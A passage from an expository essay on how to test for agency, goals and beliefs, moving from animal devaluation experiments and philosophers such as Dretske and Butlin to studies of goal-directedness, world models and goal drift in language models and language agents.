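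Free food might also make an animal press less simply by filling it up. In *Controlling one's world*, the experimenters addressed this by training marmosets to perform two actions, each of which earned a different kind of juice. The marmosets performed an action less when the free juice was the kind that action earned than when it was the other kind.

Suppose our two machines now also receive food with probability 0.9 whenever they rest. Pressing then adds nothing to their chance of food (0.9 − 0.9 = 0), but it still takes effort. The model-based learner will rest once it has learned this. So will the model-free learner, because its score for resting rises towards 0.9 as the free food arrives. Contingency degradation doesn't distinguish these two machines, because it lets them experience the new arrangement. It does identify a third kind of machine, which presses whenever it sees the lever,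 whatever the result.

Many animals sometimes behave like this third machine. In an *omission* experiment, the animal gets food only if it does *not* respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal, and so pecked at the signal. When pecking began to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

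Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal might persist like this because its action still seems to work some of the time. They had in mind Hershberger's experiment, in which chicks kept approaching a food bowl although this got them food only about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon started pecking again precisely when not pecking had been rewarded. A bird acting on a belief about what pecking achieves would have learned not to peck. The model-free learner would do better than the pigeon, since its score for pecking would fall to 0 and its score for waiting would rise.

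An animal can also pass the test for desire and fail the test for belief. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports an experiment in which some rats received the drug MK-801 when the experimenters reactivated their memory of the task. These rats still responded less when the food lost its value, but they were less sensitive to whether their responses produced it. They may simply have been drawn towards a place they associated with food, which would attract them less once the food lost its value, so Heyes and Dickinson were right to require evidence of the belief as well as the desire.

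### Dretske on how a state gets its meaning

Fred Dretske wanted to know how the *meaning* of an internal state could help explain behaviour. When a bird sees a red pellet and pecks at it, a pattern of activity in its visual system causes the peck. The bird's muscles respond only to nerve signals, so it isn't obvious why the pattern's meaning, "red pellet", should matter.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's answer as three conditions. First, an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment. Second, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state. Third, it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature. In the bird's case, pecking at red pellets was rewarding, so the bird learned to peck when it was in the visual state that correlates with them. Had the state correlated with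 gravel instead, the bird would not have learned this. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now causes pecking, and Dretske concludes that the bird acts because of what it thinks.

A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, because it never learned to switch on the heating when the room is cold. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have some internal state that tracks the season, but natural selection rather than learning gave that state its role. Dennett asked why learning should count when design and evolution don't. Butlin thinks more can be said in answer to Dennett, but grants Dretske the point to raise a different objection.

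Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network assigned each category a probability for a given image, and the training algorithm adjusted its connections to make the correct label more probable. As a result, some pattern inside the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network learned to output "panda" when the pattern occurred. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts in some minimal way, but he would then have to accept that a spam filter does too.

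### Butlin on instrumental value

Butlin thinks the difference lies in what a system's learning responds to. AlexNet learned from the correct answer for each image, and its answer for one image did not affect which image came next. A program that learns by trial and reward receives only its reward and information about its new situation, which its own output helped to bring about. It can therefore learn to produce an output for the sake of what that output makes possible later, which Butlin calls its *instrumental value*.

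Suppose that in a game, moving left earns 1 point immediately, while moving right earns nothing but leads to a position where the next move earns 10. With a discount of 0.9 for each step of delay, the model-free player's score for moving right eventually reaches 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it moves right and gives up the immediate point. AlexNet's training method could not produce this kind of behaviour.

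On Butlin's account, an agent has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that was sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influenced this process, and its function is to increase reward over whole episodes of interaction. The model-free player meets this criterion despite failing the devaluation test. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems that learn by reward satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

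Our two learning machines show why a model matters when we explain an action by giving reasons. We can say that the model-based learner pressed the lever because pressing was likely to bring food and food was worth having. Each part of that explanation corresponds to a state that helped cause the press. For the model-free learner, we can say only that pressing had a high score.

Butlin's criterion excludes some systems that people might expect it to include. One is a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Its choices never change the situation it faces next, so there is no instrumental value for it to learn. Yet the same program might qualify in a maze, and it seems odd for its agency to depend on the layout of its world. Butlin also excludes a planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world, because the planner learned nothing. But such a planner would pass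 the devaluation test as soon as someone changed the value of food.

A mimic is the hardest case for behavioural tests. Suppose an engineer records what a reward-trained player does in every position, then trains a second network to copy it in the way AlexNet learned its labels. The two systems make the same moves. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because instrumental value shaped the copy's behaviour only through the data the engineer collected. He also thinks a reward-trained system remains an agent if its engineers stop its learning, since its earlier learning still explains what it does.

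On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history, so no behavioural test could separate the mimic from the original. That would be a serious practical problem with animals, but engineers usually know how they trained a machine, so the criterion is fairly easy to apply to artificial systems. Whether it is the right criterion depends on whether we think agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does or on how it works now. Someone who wants to predict what the two networks will do next has no reason to treat them differently.

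### Projective simulation

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also argues that an agent must have learned to do what it does, because an agent needs control over its actions and can acquire it only by learning. He illustrates this with *projective simulation*, a model in which a program's memory is a network of remembered inputs and outputs. An input starts a random walk through the network, and the program produces the output where the walk ends.

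In Räz's main example, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. Each connection between an arrow and a move starts with a weight of 1, so at first the program picks either move with probability 0.5. In the simplest version, every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection used. After eight successes with the right-pointing arrow, the weights for that arrow are 9 and 1, and the program makes the correct move with probability 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

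Räz does not count the program's first moves as actions, because its designers chose everything that led to them except a random draw. After training, the probabilities of its moves come from its own interactions with the attacker, so he is willing to call the moves actions in a very rudimentary sense. He compares it with a program that always moves at random and with one whose designers hard-wired the correct responses. The hard-wired program blocks every attack from the start, but its designers deserve the credit for that.

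If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the hard-wired program will then fail every time, while the learning program will eventually recover. A version of the learning program that gradually forgets recovers faster, but it never becomes quite as reliable while the meanings stay fixed.

This is a thin form of agency, as Räz acknowledges. The designers still chose the memory's structure and the learning rule, and the program doesn't represent reasons or intentions. The simple version stores nothing about what a successful block is good for, so it would also fail a devaluation test. It may not meet Butlin's criterion either, because its moves don't affect which arrow it sees next. Richer versions do better on some of these points, since they can replay remembered episodes and put together new ones before acting.

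### When success implies a model of the world

A devaluation test changes the value of one outcome, so a machine could pass it with a tiny model that covers one lever and one kind of food. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a system can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, we can work out an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone.

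They treat a system as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal may be to reach some state next, to reach it eventually, to achieve several sub-goals in order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

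The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The system can see the whole state, and it doesn't act at random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Then for every probability P that an action in one state leads to another, its choices determine an estimate with

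error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a lever that yields food with probability 0.9 and a system with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when n = 11 and 0.045 when n = 101. Even a system that often fails must make choices that reveal an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays the same on long enough sequences of sub-goals.

The proof works by offering the system a series of bets. Suppose the system will press the lever ten times and can aim to get food either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. Each option requires a different first move, so that move shows which one the system chose. If each press has a 0.9 chance of yielding food, the probability of getting food more than 8 times is 0.74, so "more than 8" is the better choice when *r* is 8. The probability of getting food at most 9 times is 0.65, so "at most 9" is better when *r* is 9. An investigator who sees the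 system switch at 9 can estimate that the lever works about nine times out of ten, without looking inside the system.

Richens and colleagues also tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average as long as the systems did well on most long goals.

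The theorem does not extend to short-sighted systems, which are good only at goals they can achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted system's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To choose between two levers, it needs only to identify the one more likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether that lever worked 90% or 60% of the time. Such a system may still have a model, but it doesn't need one, and we can't recover one from its behaviour.

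What the theorem proves about more far-sighted systems is also limited. Richens and colleagues say that it shows a model is encoded in the system's policy, not that the system uses the model to plan or knows what the model contains. A table like Block's, with the best move for every goal and history, would meet the theorem's conditions. An investigator could recover the probabilities from the table, although nothing inside it had ever calculated with them. The theorem also treats goals as inputs that somebody supplies, so it gives evidence that a system contains information about its world, but not that it has stored goals.

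*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act at random or can't see the whole state. For a system that acts at random, δ must be below one half. Otherwise, it could toss a coin on every bet and still reach half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its performance.

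Cifuentes points out that his result holds even for a system that cannot tell one state from another. Because the goals have no time limit, such a system can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and it may achieve a goal without realising it. It only has to work out which bet has better odds. He says the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that a system would not need to know the underlying world if its goals concerned only what it could observe.

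Most real systems are good at some parts of their environment and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when a system falls short of the required competence, some incorrect model of the environment fits its behaviour as well as the correct one does. Its choices may still reveal the probabilities that matter most for its success, such as those at a bottleneck it must pass through, but not the rest.

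### How the tests can mislead

A machine may have learned to pass a test without having the stored beliefs or goals the test is meant to detect. Suppose an engineer trains Butlin's mimic on thousands of examples of the model-based learner's behaviour, some with food worth 1 and some with food worth 0. The mimic could learn the rule "press if food is worth 1, rest if it is worth 0". It would then stop pressing when the food lost its value, without storing anything about what the lever does. This is an urgent concern for language models, because their training text includes accounts of these experiments. The investigator should therefore include changes that did not occur in training, such as swapping which lever produces which food, or making a previously worthless food valuable.

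A system may also fail such a test for reasons unrelated to whether it has the goal. Heyes and Dickinson imagine a researcher who expects rats to work differently for sugar solution once she makes them thirsty instead of hungry. If nothing changes, she may conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. But earlier experiments had shown that this shift does change rats' behaviour if they have already had sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues likewise found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever-pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. The rats first had to learn what the food was worth to them when they weren't hungry.

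Similarly, some people with psychosis do poorly on the vending machine task, but nobody would conclude that they have no goals. A planner that looks only two moves ahead may enter a trap that closes on the third move, even if its model assigns an enormous penalty to being trapped. Before deciding that a system lacks a goal, an investigator should check separately that it has registered the change in value, that it still knows what its actions do, and that it can plan far enough ahead. With a rat, she can check the first by offering it the food and seeing whether it eats.

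Finally, an investigator may credit a system with its designer's foresight. Heyes and Dickinson raise the same problem about evolution, which can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its usual surroundings even if the animal isn't reasoning. They conclude that we can tell the difference only when actions have unusual consequences. A programmer who expects a devaluation test can add the rule "if the food makes you ill, stop pressing the lever", and the machine will pass. But the programmer made the connection between the food and the lever, and the machine will keep pressing if the food becomes worthless for a reason she didn't anticipate.

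The builder programmed the model-based learner to multiply each outcome's probability by its value, but she didn't need to know what the lever would produce or that the food would later lose its value. The system learned both facts on its own.

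## What the tests show in language models and language agents

A rat in a devaluation test sees the lever in front of it and carries what it has learned in its brain, so the stimulus and the memory are easy to tell apart. A language model receives both as text. When the website agent restarts the server on Friday, its prompt contains Friday's error log, Monday's note, the owner's task and anything the model has already written that day. How much the agent's stored states make it independent of the current stimulus therefore depends on how much of this text we count as the stimulus.

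### What is the current stimulus?

We could count everything in the context window. The network's parameters are fixed, so once we know the whole text, knowing separately what is in the notes file doesn't help us predict the action:

I(action; note | whole context) = 0 bits.

On this view, the agent is an extremely complicated reflex. Perrier and Bennett (2025) come close to this view in *Position* when they describe an agent's external memory as just another form of context.

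For a chatbot, it is more natural to count only the latest message as the stimulus. If a user mentions a nut allergy in her first message and asks for a cake recipe in her tenth, a chatbot that leaves out the almonds has used information from outside the tenth message. But the result then depends on how the software divides the text into messages. Monday's note is part of the stimulus if the scaffold puts it in the same message as Friday's log, but it is a memory if the scaffold sends it one message earlier.

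The remaining option is to count as input only what the scaffold receives from outside, which on Friday is the error log. The note is then a stored state. In our earlier example, it contributed about 0.53 bits to the decision, so the agent's behaviour is decoupled from the log to that extent.

| What we count as the stimulus | What is stored | Friday's restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole context window | Only the network's weights | A reflex |
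| The latest message | Also the earlier messages | Depends on which message contains the note |
| What the scaffold receives from outside | Also the notes, the task and the model's own plans | Decoupled from the error log |

What counts as the stimulus depends on where we draw the system's boundary. For the bare network, it is the whole context, all of which reaches the network from outside. For a language agent that includes a scaffold and files, it is only what comes in from the world, because the notes file is inside the agent, as a rat's memory is inside the rat. If we counted the whole context as the agent's stimulus, we could also count the nerve signals that reach a rat's muscles as the rat's stimulus, and then no animal would ever act on a memory.

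### Holding the message fixed and changing the memory

An investigator can run the same experiment whichever answer she prefers. She keeps the latest message the same, changes one stored item, and checks whether the action changes as one would expect from the item's content. Outcome devaluation experiments use the same logic, in that the rat faces the same lever after learning something new about the food.

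Suppose the latest message reports that the website's main server has stopped responding. The agent's notes describe two other servers, one in Frankfurt and one in Dublin. The investigator prepares four versions of the notes and writes down her predictions before the first run.

| Version of the notes | Prediction if the agent uses their content |
| --- | --- |
| Frankfurt is a spare, and Dublin holds customer records | It sends visitors to Frankfurt |
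| The same facts in different words | It sends visitors to Frankfurt |
| The two cities swapped | It sends visitors to Dublin |
| An unrelated line about office hours | It has no reason to prefer either city |

She needs many runs of each version, because the software picks the model's words partly at random. If the agent chooses Frankfurt in 46 of 50 runs with the original notes, 45 with the reworded notes and 3 with the cities swapped, its choice depends on the content of the notes. If rewording alone lowers the number to 25, the agent is reacting largely to the wording. The notes shouldn't include instructions for when the main server fails, or the agent could pass by copying them.

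To test a goal, she keeps the notes the same and changes the task. An agent that has to keep the site online should move the visitors at once, but one whose top priority is protecting the customer records might first check that the failure isn't an attack.

Asking the agent about its own states is a poor substitute for this procedure. Szeider's slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) describe an experiment in which agents had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each submission, the agent rated how unpleasant its state was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some agents also had a tool that was presented as restoring their equilibrium but only added a line of text saying that it had done so. Using it lowered the ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. A tool that only reported normal operation had little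 effect. The ratings may never have reflected anything inside the model, or the text may have changed something real, as a placebo can in a person. Szeider points out that in either case the ratings don't show the state of the task.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to compare a language model's behaviour with its internal states. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The model had to cross a square grid to reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

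Arghal and colleagues tested the model on grids 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with wall densities from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2. They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations, and the model attempted each grid ten times. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

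They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. A model that habitually headed right, like the mouse that always turned right, would have done worse when the goal moved to the left.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key there (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but there were only about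 100 runs of each, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If so, its attraction to keys was a stored disposition that competed with the goal in the prompt. It would count as a stored state even if we treated the whole context as the stimulus, because it came from the weights.

### What the probes found

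Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's internal activity just before and just after it reasoned. One probe predicted what each square of the grid contained. Using the activity from before reasoning, it was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on grids 11 squares wide. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, was right 39.1% of the time on those grids, so the model apparently doesn't store the map in a simple form.

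The map was also blurred. The probe identified the true goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. When it was limited to one square, that square was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map that a probe read from its activity fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Before reasoning, this probe could predict all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, but the activity after reasoning was less informative about sequences of this length. The model seems to start with a rough map and a rough plan, then narrow them down to one step.

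If the decoded map were the model's belief about the grid, we would expect it to explain the model's moves, including its mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been moving sensibly towards where it represented the goal. But even a wrong map would make some mistakes look correct by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal.

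Overall, the decoded map explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, with about 82.5% of moves correct on the map and about 87% on the grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they had reduced a blurred goal to one square. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps explained the moves better than the real grid did, though allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

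The researchers found a larger gap between behaviour and internal evidence when they altered the model's internal activity as if the goal, or the model itself, were on a different square. This changed the model's choice of move only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not change the move. So the probes found information about the goal, but nobody has shown that the model used it in that form. The 2023 work on Othello gives stronger evidence, because changing the network's representation of the board also changed its moves.

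This experiment doesn't test whether the model acts on a memory of a goal, because the goal was always in view. Arghal and colleagues had first tried hiding most of the grid, so that the model could see only squares within three steps and those it had already uncovered. Although it also received a full record of its moves, it returned to areas it had already explored, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of the strongest models at the time, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about their current position rather than where they had been.

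The context window contained the record of past moves, yet this record barely affected what the models did. An investigator therefore can't assume that a stored item guides an agent just because the scaffold supplies it. However, the trials were preliminary, and GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025. Arghal and colleagues think the models failed because their training included few problems of this kind, which later training could change.

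### Having an ability and using it

A model that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

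A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Because each model is scored against its own abilities, a less capable model that uses its abilities fully can score higher than a more capable one that doesn't.

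Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately to estimate what a model could do. In the tower task, the model can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every height as carefully as in that test.

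The first of three other tasks was to work out how to divide a set of blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, the model also had to build the towers, in an environment that replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The third was the same as the second, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on these tasks, using three to five blocks. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top two seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the difference was within the margin of error.

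Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without doing so.

The scores did not depend only on skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so their scores on this combined task were lower. No model did the combined task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model.

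Models may get worse as the text gets longer, but that can't be the full explanation. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they did the whole task themselves.

A more difficult possibility is that the models were also pursuing other goals. Developers may have trained them to answer briefly and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A low score could therefore mean that the model has few goals or that it has goals other than the one in the prompt.

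All eight models are several generations old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, because their output repeatedly included made-up replies from the environment.

### Keeping a goal and choosing one

A model can put effort into a short task and still lose its goal during a long one. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as the text grew and they became more likely to continue patterns in it.

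The original goal remained in the agent's instructions, so an agent that drifted still had access to it, but other text had gained more influence over its actions.

Someone had given these agents their goal. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents whose instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." As soon as an agent finished a response, the scaffold started it again with its full history and the note it had just written to itself. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

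All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set up projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. In one run, OpenAI's o3 first read about ant colonies, then invented an algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" to mark routes to avoid. It analysed the algorithm mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

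The agents' later work built on what they had stored in earlier cycles, and no one had requested ants as a topic. But the agents had instructions to explore continuously and choose their own topics, so they did not start exploring on their own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes a similar agent that reuses information from earlier runs and sets its own tasks, but it can set tasks only because its designers added that ability.

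The differences between models are better evidence of an internal cause. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. The models all received the same instructions, so most of the difference probably came from what each had learned in training. Szeider set the models to generate text with little or no randomness, which may explain some of the agreement between runs. It can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 had the lowest randomness setting and behaved differently each time.

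### Evidence of beliefs

The evidence that language models represent facts is fairly strong. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the models meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The internal states should carry information about the world, help cause the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from selection. In the Othello experiment, for example, the network had seen only lists of moves, not the rules or the board, yet probes that read the board from its internal states were wrong about only 1.7% of the squares.

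*Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview with a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, covers a more direct test. A model's internal activity differs systematically between statements it treats as true and statements it treats as false. Researchers can push the activity from one pattern towards the other, and the model then answers, for example, as if Paris were not the capital of France. This is a version of the hold-and-vary procedure inside the network, since the question stays the same and only an internal state changes.

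A state that affects how a model answers questions may still not be a full belief, because beliefs also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act, and they find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which no single experiment is likely to settle.

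### Evidence of intentions

Williams looks for five features of human intentions. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world. It can concern the distant future and can be abstract, like the intention to get a well-paid job. It commits a person to one course of action and shapes her further planning.

One candidate is the *function vector*, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a certain kind of task. If the prompt contains pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", the model forms a pattern that leads it to produce opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues extracted this pattern and inserted it while the model was processing the word "common" on its own, and the model produced "rare".

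Researchers at Anthropic found another candidate by asking Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

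The planned rhyme complicates the question of what counts as the stimulus. When Claude began the second line, the word "rabbit" was not in its context, so the plan was an internal state rather than text. Suppressing that state makes the "rabbit" ending unlikely even though the text stays the same. Someone who counts the whole context as the stimulus could argue that the first line still determined the plan, but people's plans have causes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they have read.

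Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways and not in others. They direct the output, and some of them are fairly abstract or look ahead, but they resemble intentions least in commitment. A planned rhyme only has to last for one line, unlike an intention to catch the early train. In a more optimistic paper, Williams, Nina Rajcic and others argue that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art.

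A written plan can last much longer than a planned rhyme, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it either. In one of Szeider's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. When the cycle began, the model read its stored description of itself instead.

Williams also asks whether these states have the *function* of directing behaviour. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. A state that steers the model's own writing could be a by-product of this, in which case training never selected it for steering. Later training that rewards the model for what it writes would strengthen the case that the state has that function.

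*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that findings about a model's internal states may not carry over from artificial test conditions to ordinary use, so they cannot establish beliefs, desires or intentions without behavioural evidence. The grid experiment supports this caution, because a probe could read the model's map where changing the map had no effect. Reading transcripts is not a complete alternative, because models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and may store states that the transcripts don't show.

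### Are language agents stable enough to have goals?

Perrier and Bennett argue that language agents are not agents in the normal sense, whichever criterion we use. They say that before we ask whether something has goals, we must be able to tell what it is and recognise it again later. It should be distinguishable from its surroundings, persist both within a session and from one session to the next, and not contradict itself.

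They think four features of language models threaten these conditions. The network keeps no record of earlier calls. It can respond differently to the same prompt, and a small change in wording can considerably change its answer. It interacts with the world only through text, which may be incomplete or misleading. A scaffold adds memory and tools, but the model still receives the memory as text and may ignore or contradict it.

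The lack of memory is a problem for the bare network but not for an agent with a notes file. The model may fail to use its notes, much as it neglected its past moves in the grid with hidden squares, but we can measure how often that happens with the hold-and-vary procedure. Randomness isn't a serious problem by itself either. If an agent uses a different command each time but always gets the website running again, the variation may even suggest that it is pursuing a goal. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because an agent whose apparent goal changes whenever someone rephrases a sentence can hardly be said to have one.

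Perrier and Bennett accept that how much these problems matter is largely an empirical question. Since they wrote, agents have become able to work for far longer, and in late 2026 the strongest often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person at least a day. This requires an agent to keep track of what it has tried, recover from mistakes, and make hundreds of small decisions toward the same goal. If small differences in wording regularly made it lose track of that goal, it would rarely finish. Success on these jobs is therefore good evidence against the claim that language agents fail every reasonable criterion of agency, at least for agents with good scaffolds working on clearly specified tasks.

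An agent that finishes a long job can keep a goal during one run, but it may not pursue the same goals in a new session or without a task. The result also leaves open how much of the stability comes from the model rather than the scaffold, which may repeat the task in every prompt. To test this, an investigator could remove the reminders halfway through a job and see whether the agent keeps pursuing the same goal.

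Perrier and Bennett also reply to the objection that people and companies change too. They argue that a person remains the same person however we describe her, and that a company's identity rests on stable legal practices, while a language agent's identity depends on text that anyone can cut, rearrange or share. They are right that this makes language agents hard to count. If the owner copies the website agent and its notes onto a second machine, both copies will have the information about the backups, and neither will have a better claim to have written Monday's note. But it isn't clear that a system must have a single future to act now. A bacterium can swim towards food just before it divides, even though we can't say which of the two new cells is the original.

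## Reaching a verdict on current systems

The website's owner may just want to know whether the system looking after it is an agent, and the tests give mixed results. The system can work towards one goal for hours, but it waits for her to set the goal, and it doesn't always use what it has stored. She can get a yes or no by choosing a *threshold*, a minimum that every agent must reach, or she can leave the results as a *profile*, which records how far the system has each of several capacities.

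### A threshold or a profile?

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold because people treat agents differently from other things. Someone whose cat enjoys pushing mugs off tables stops leaving mugs on tables. She can't predict every push, but she knows the sort of thing this cat does. If a language model were an agent like us, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue, we could trust it to work unsupervised. If it only has some of the qualities of an agent, we should keep fail-safes in place.

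The need for fail-safes doesn't really depend on whether a system is an agent. A company may require two signatures on a large payment even though both signatories are undoubtedly agents. It wants to know how reliable they are and what might tempt them, and it can't learn either from the fact that they are agents.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile with five dimensions.

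| Dimension | What gives a system some of it | What gives a system a lot of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Describing the system as having goals helps to predict it | It works out how good an action is from what the action leads to |
| Autonomy | It can start acting without anyone prompting it | It also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in |
| Efficacy | It acts on a physical or virtual world while a person supervises and helps | It achieves its goals in the physical world without help or monitoring |
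| Planning | It has learned to take actions for what they make possible later | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Acting for reasons | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | Dung sets no separate level |

On this account, a chatbot without tools has no autonomy or efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and can only give someone text. The same network gains some of both inside the website agent, because the scaffold keeps it running and its commands reach a server. Dung's "autonomy" is not causal autonomy, since a machine can start itself every morning and then do exactly what its operator wrote into its memory overnight.

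A profile can still support some overall verdicts. For Dung, one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A system that lacks even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, because the other four dimensions are about how a system pursues its goals. A robot that moves entirely at random starts its own movements and affects its surroundings, but it is not an agent because it has no goals. This threshold is low, since minimal goal-directedness is Dennett's criterion.

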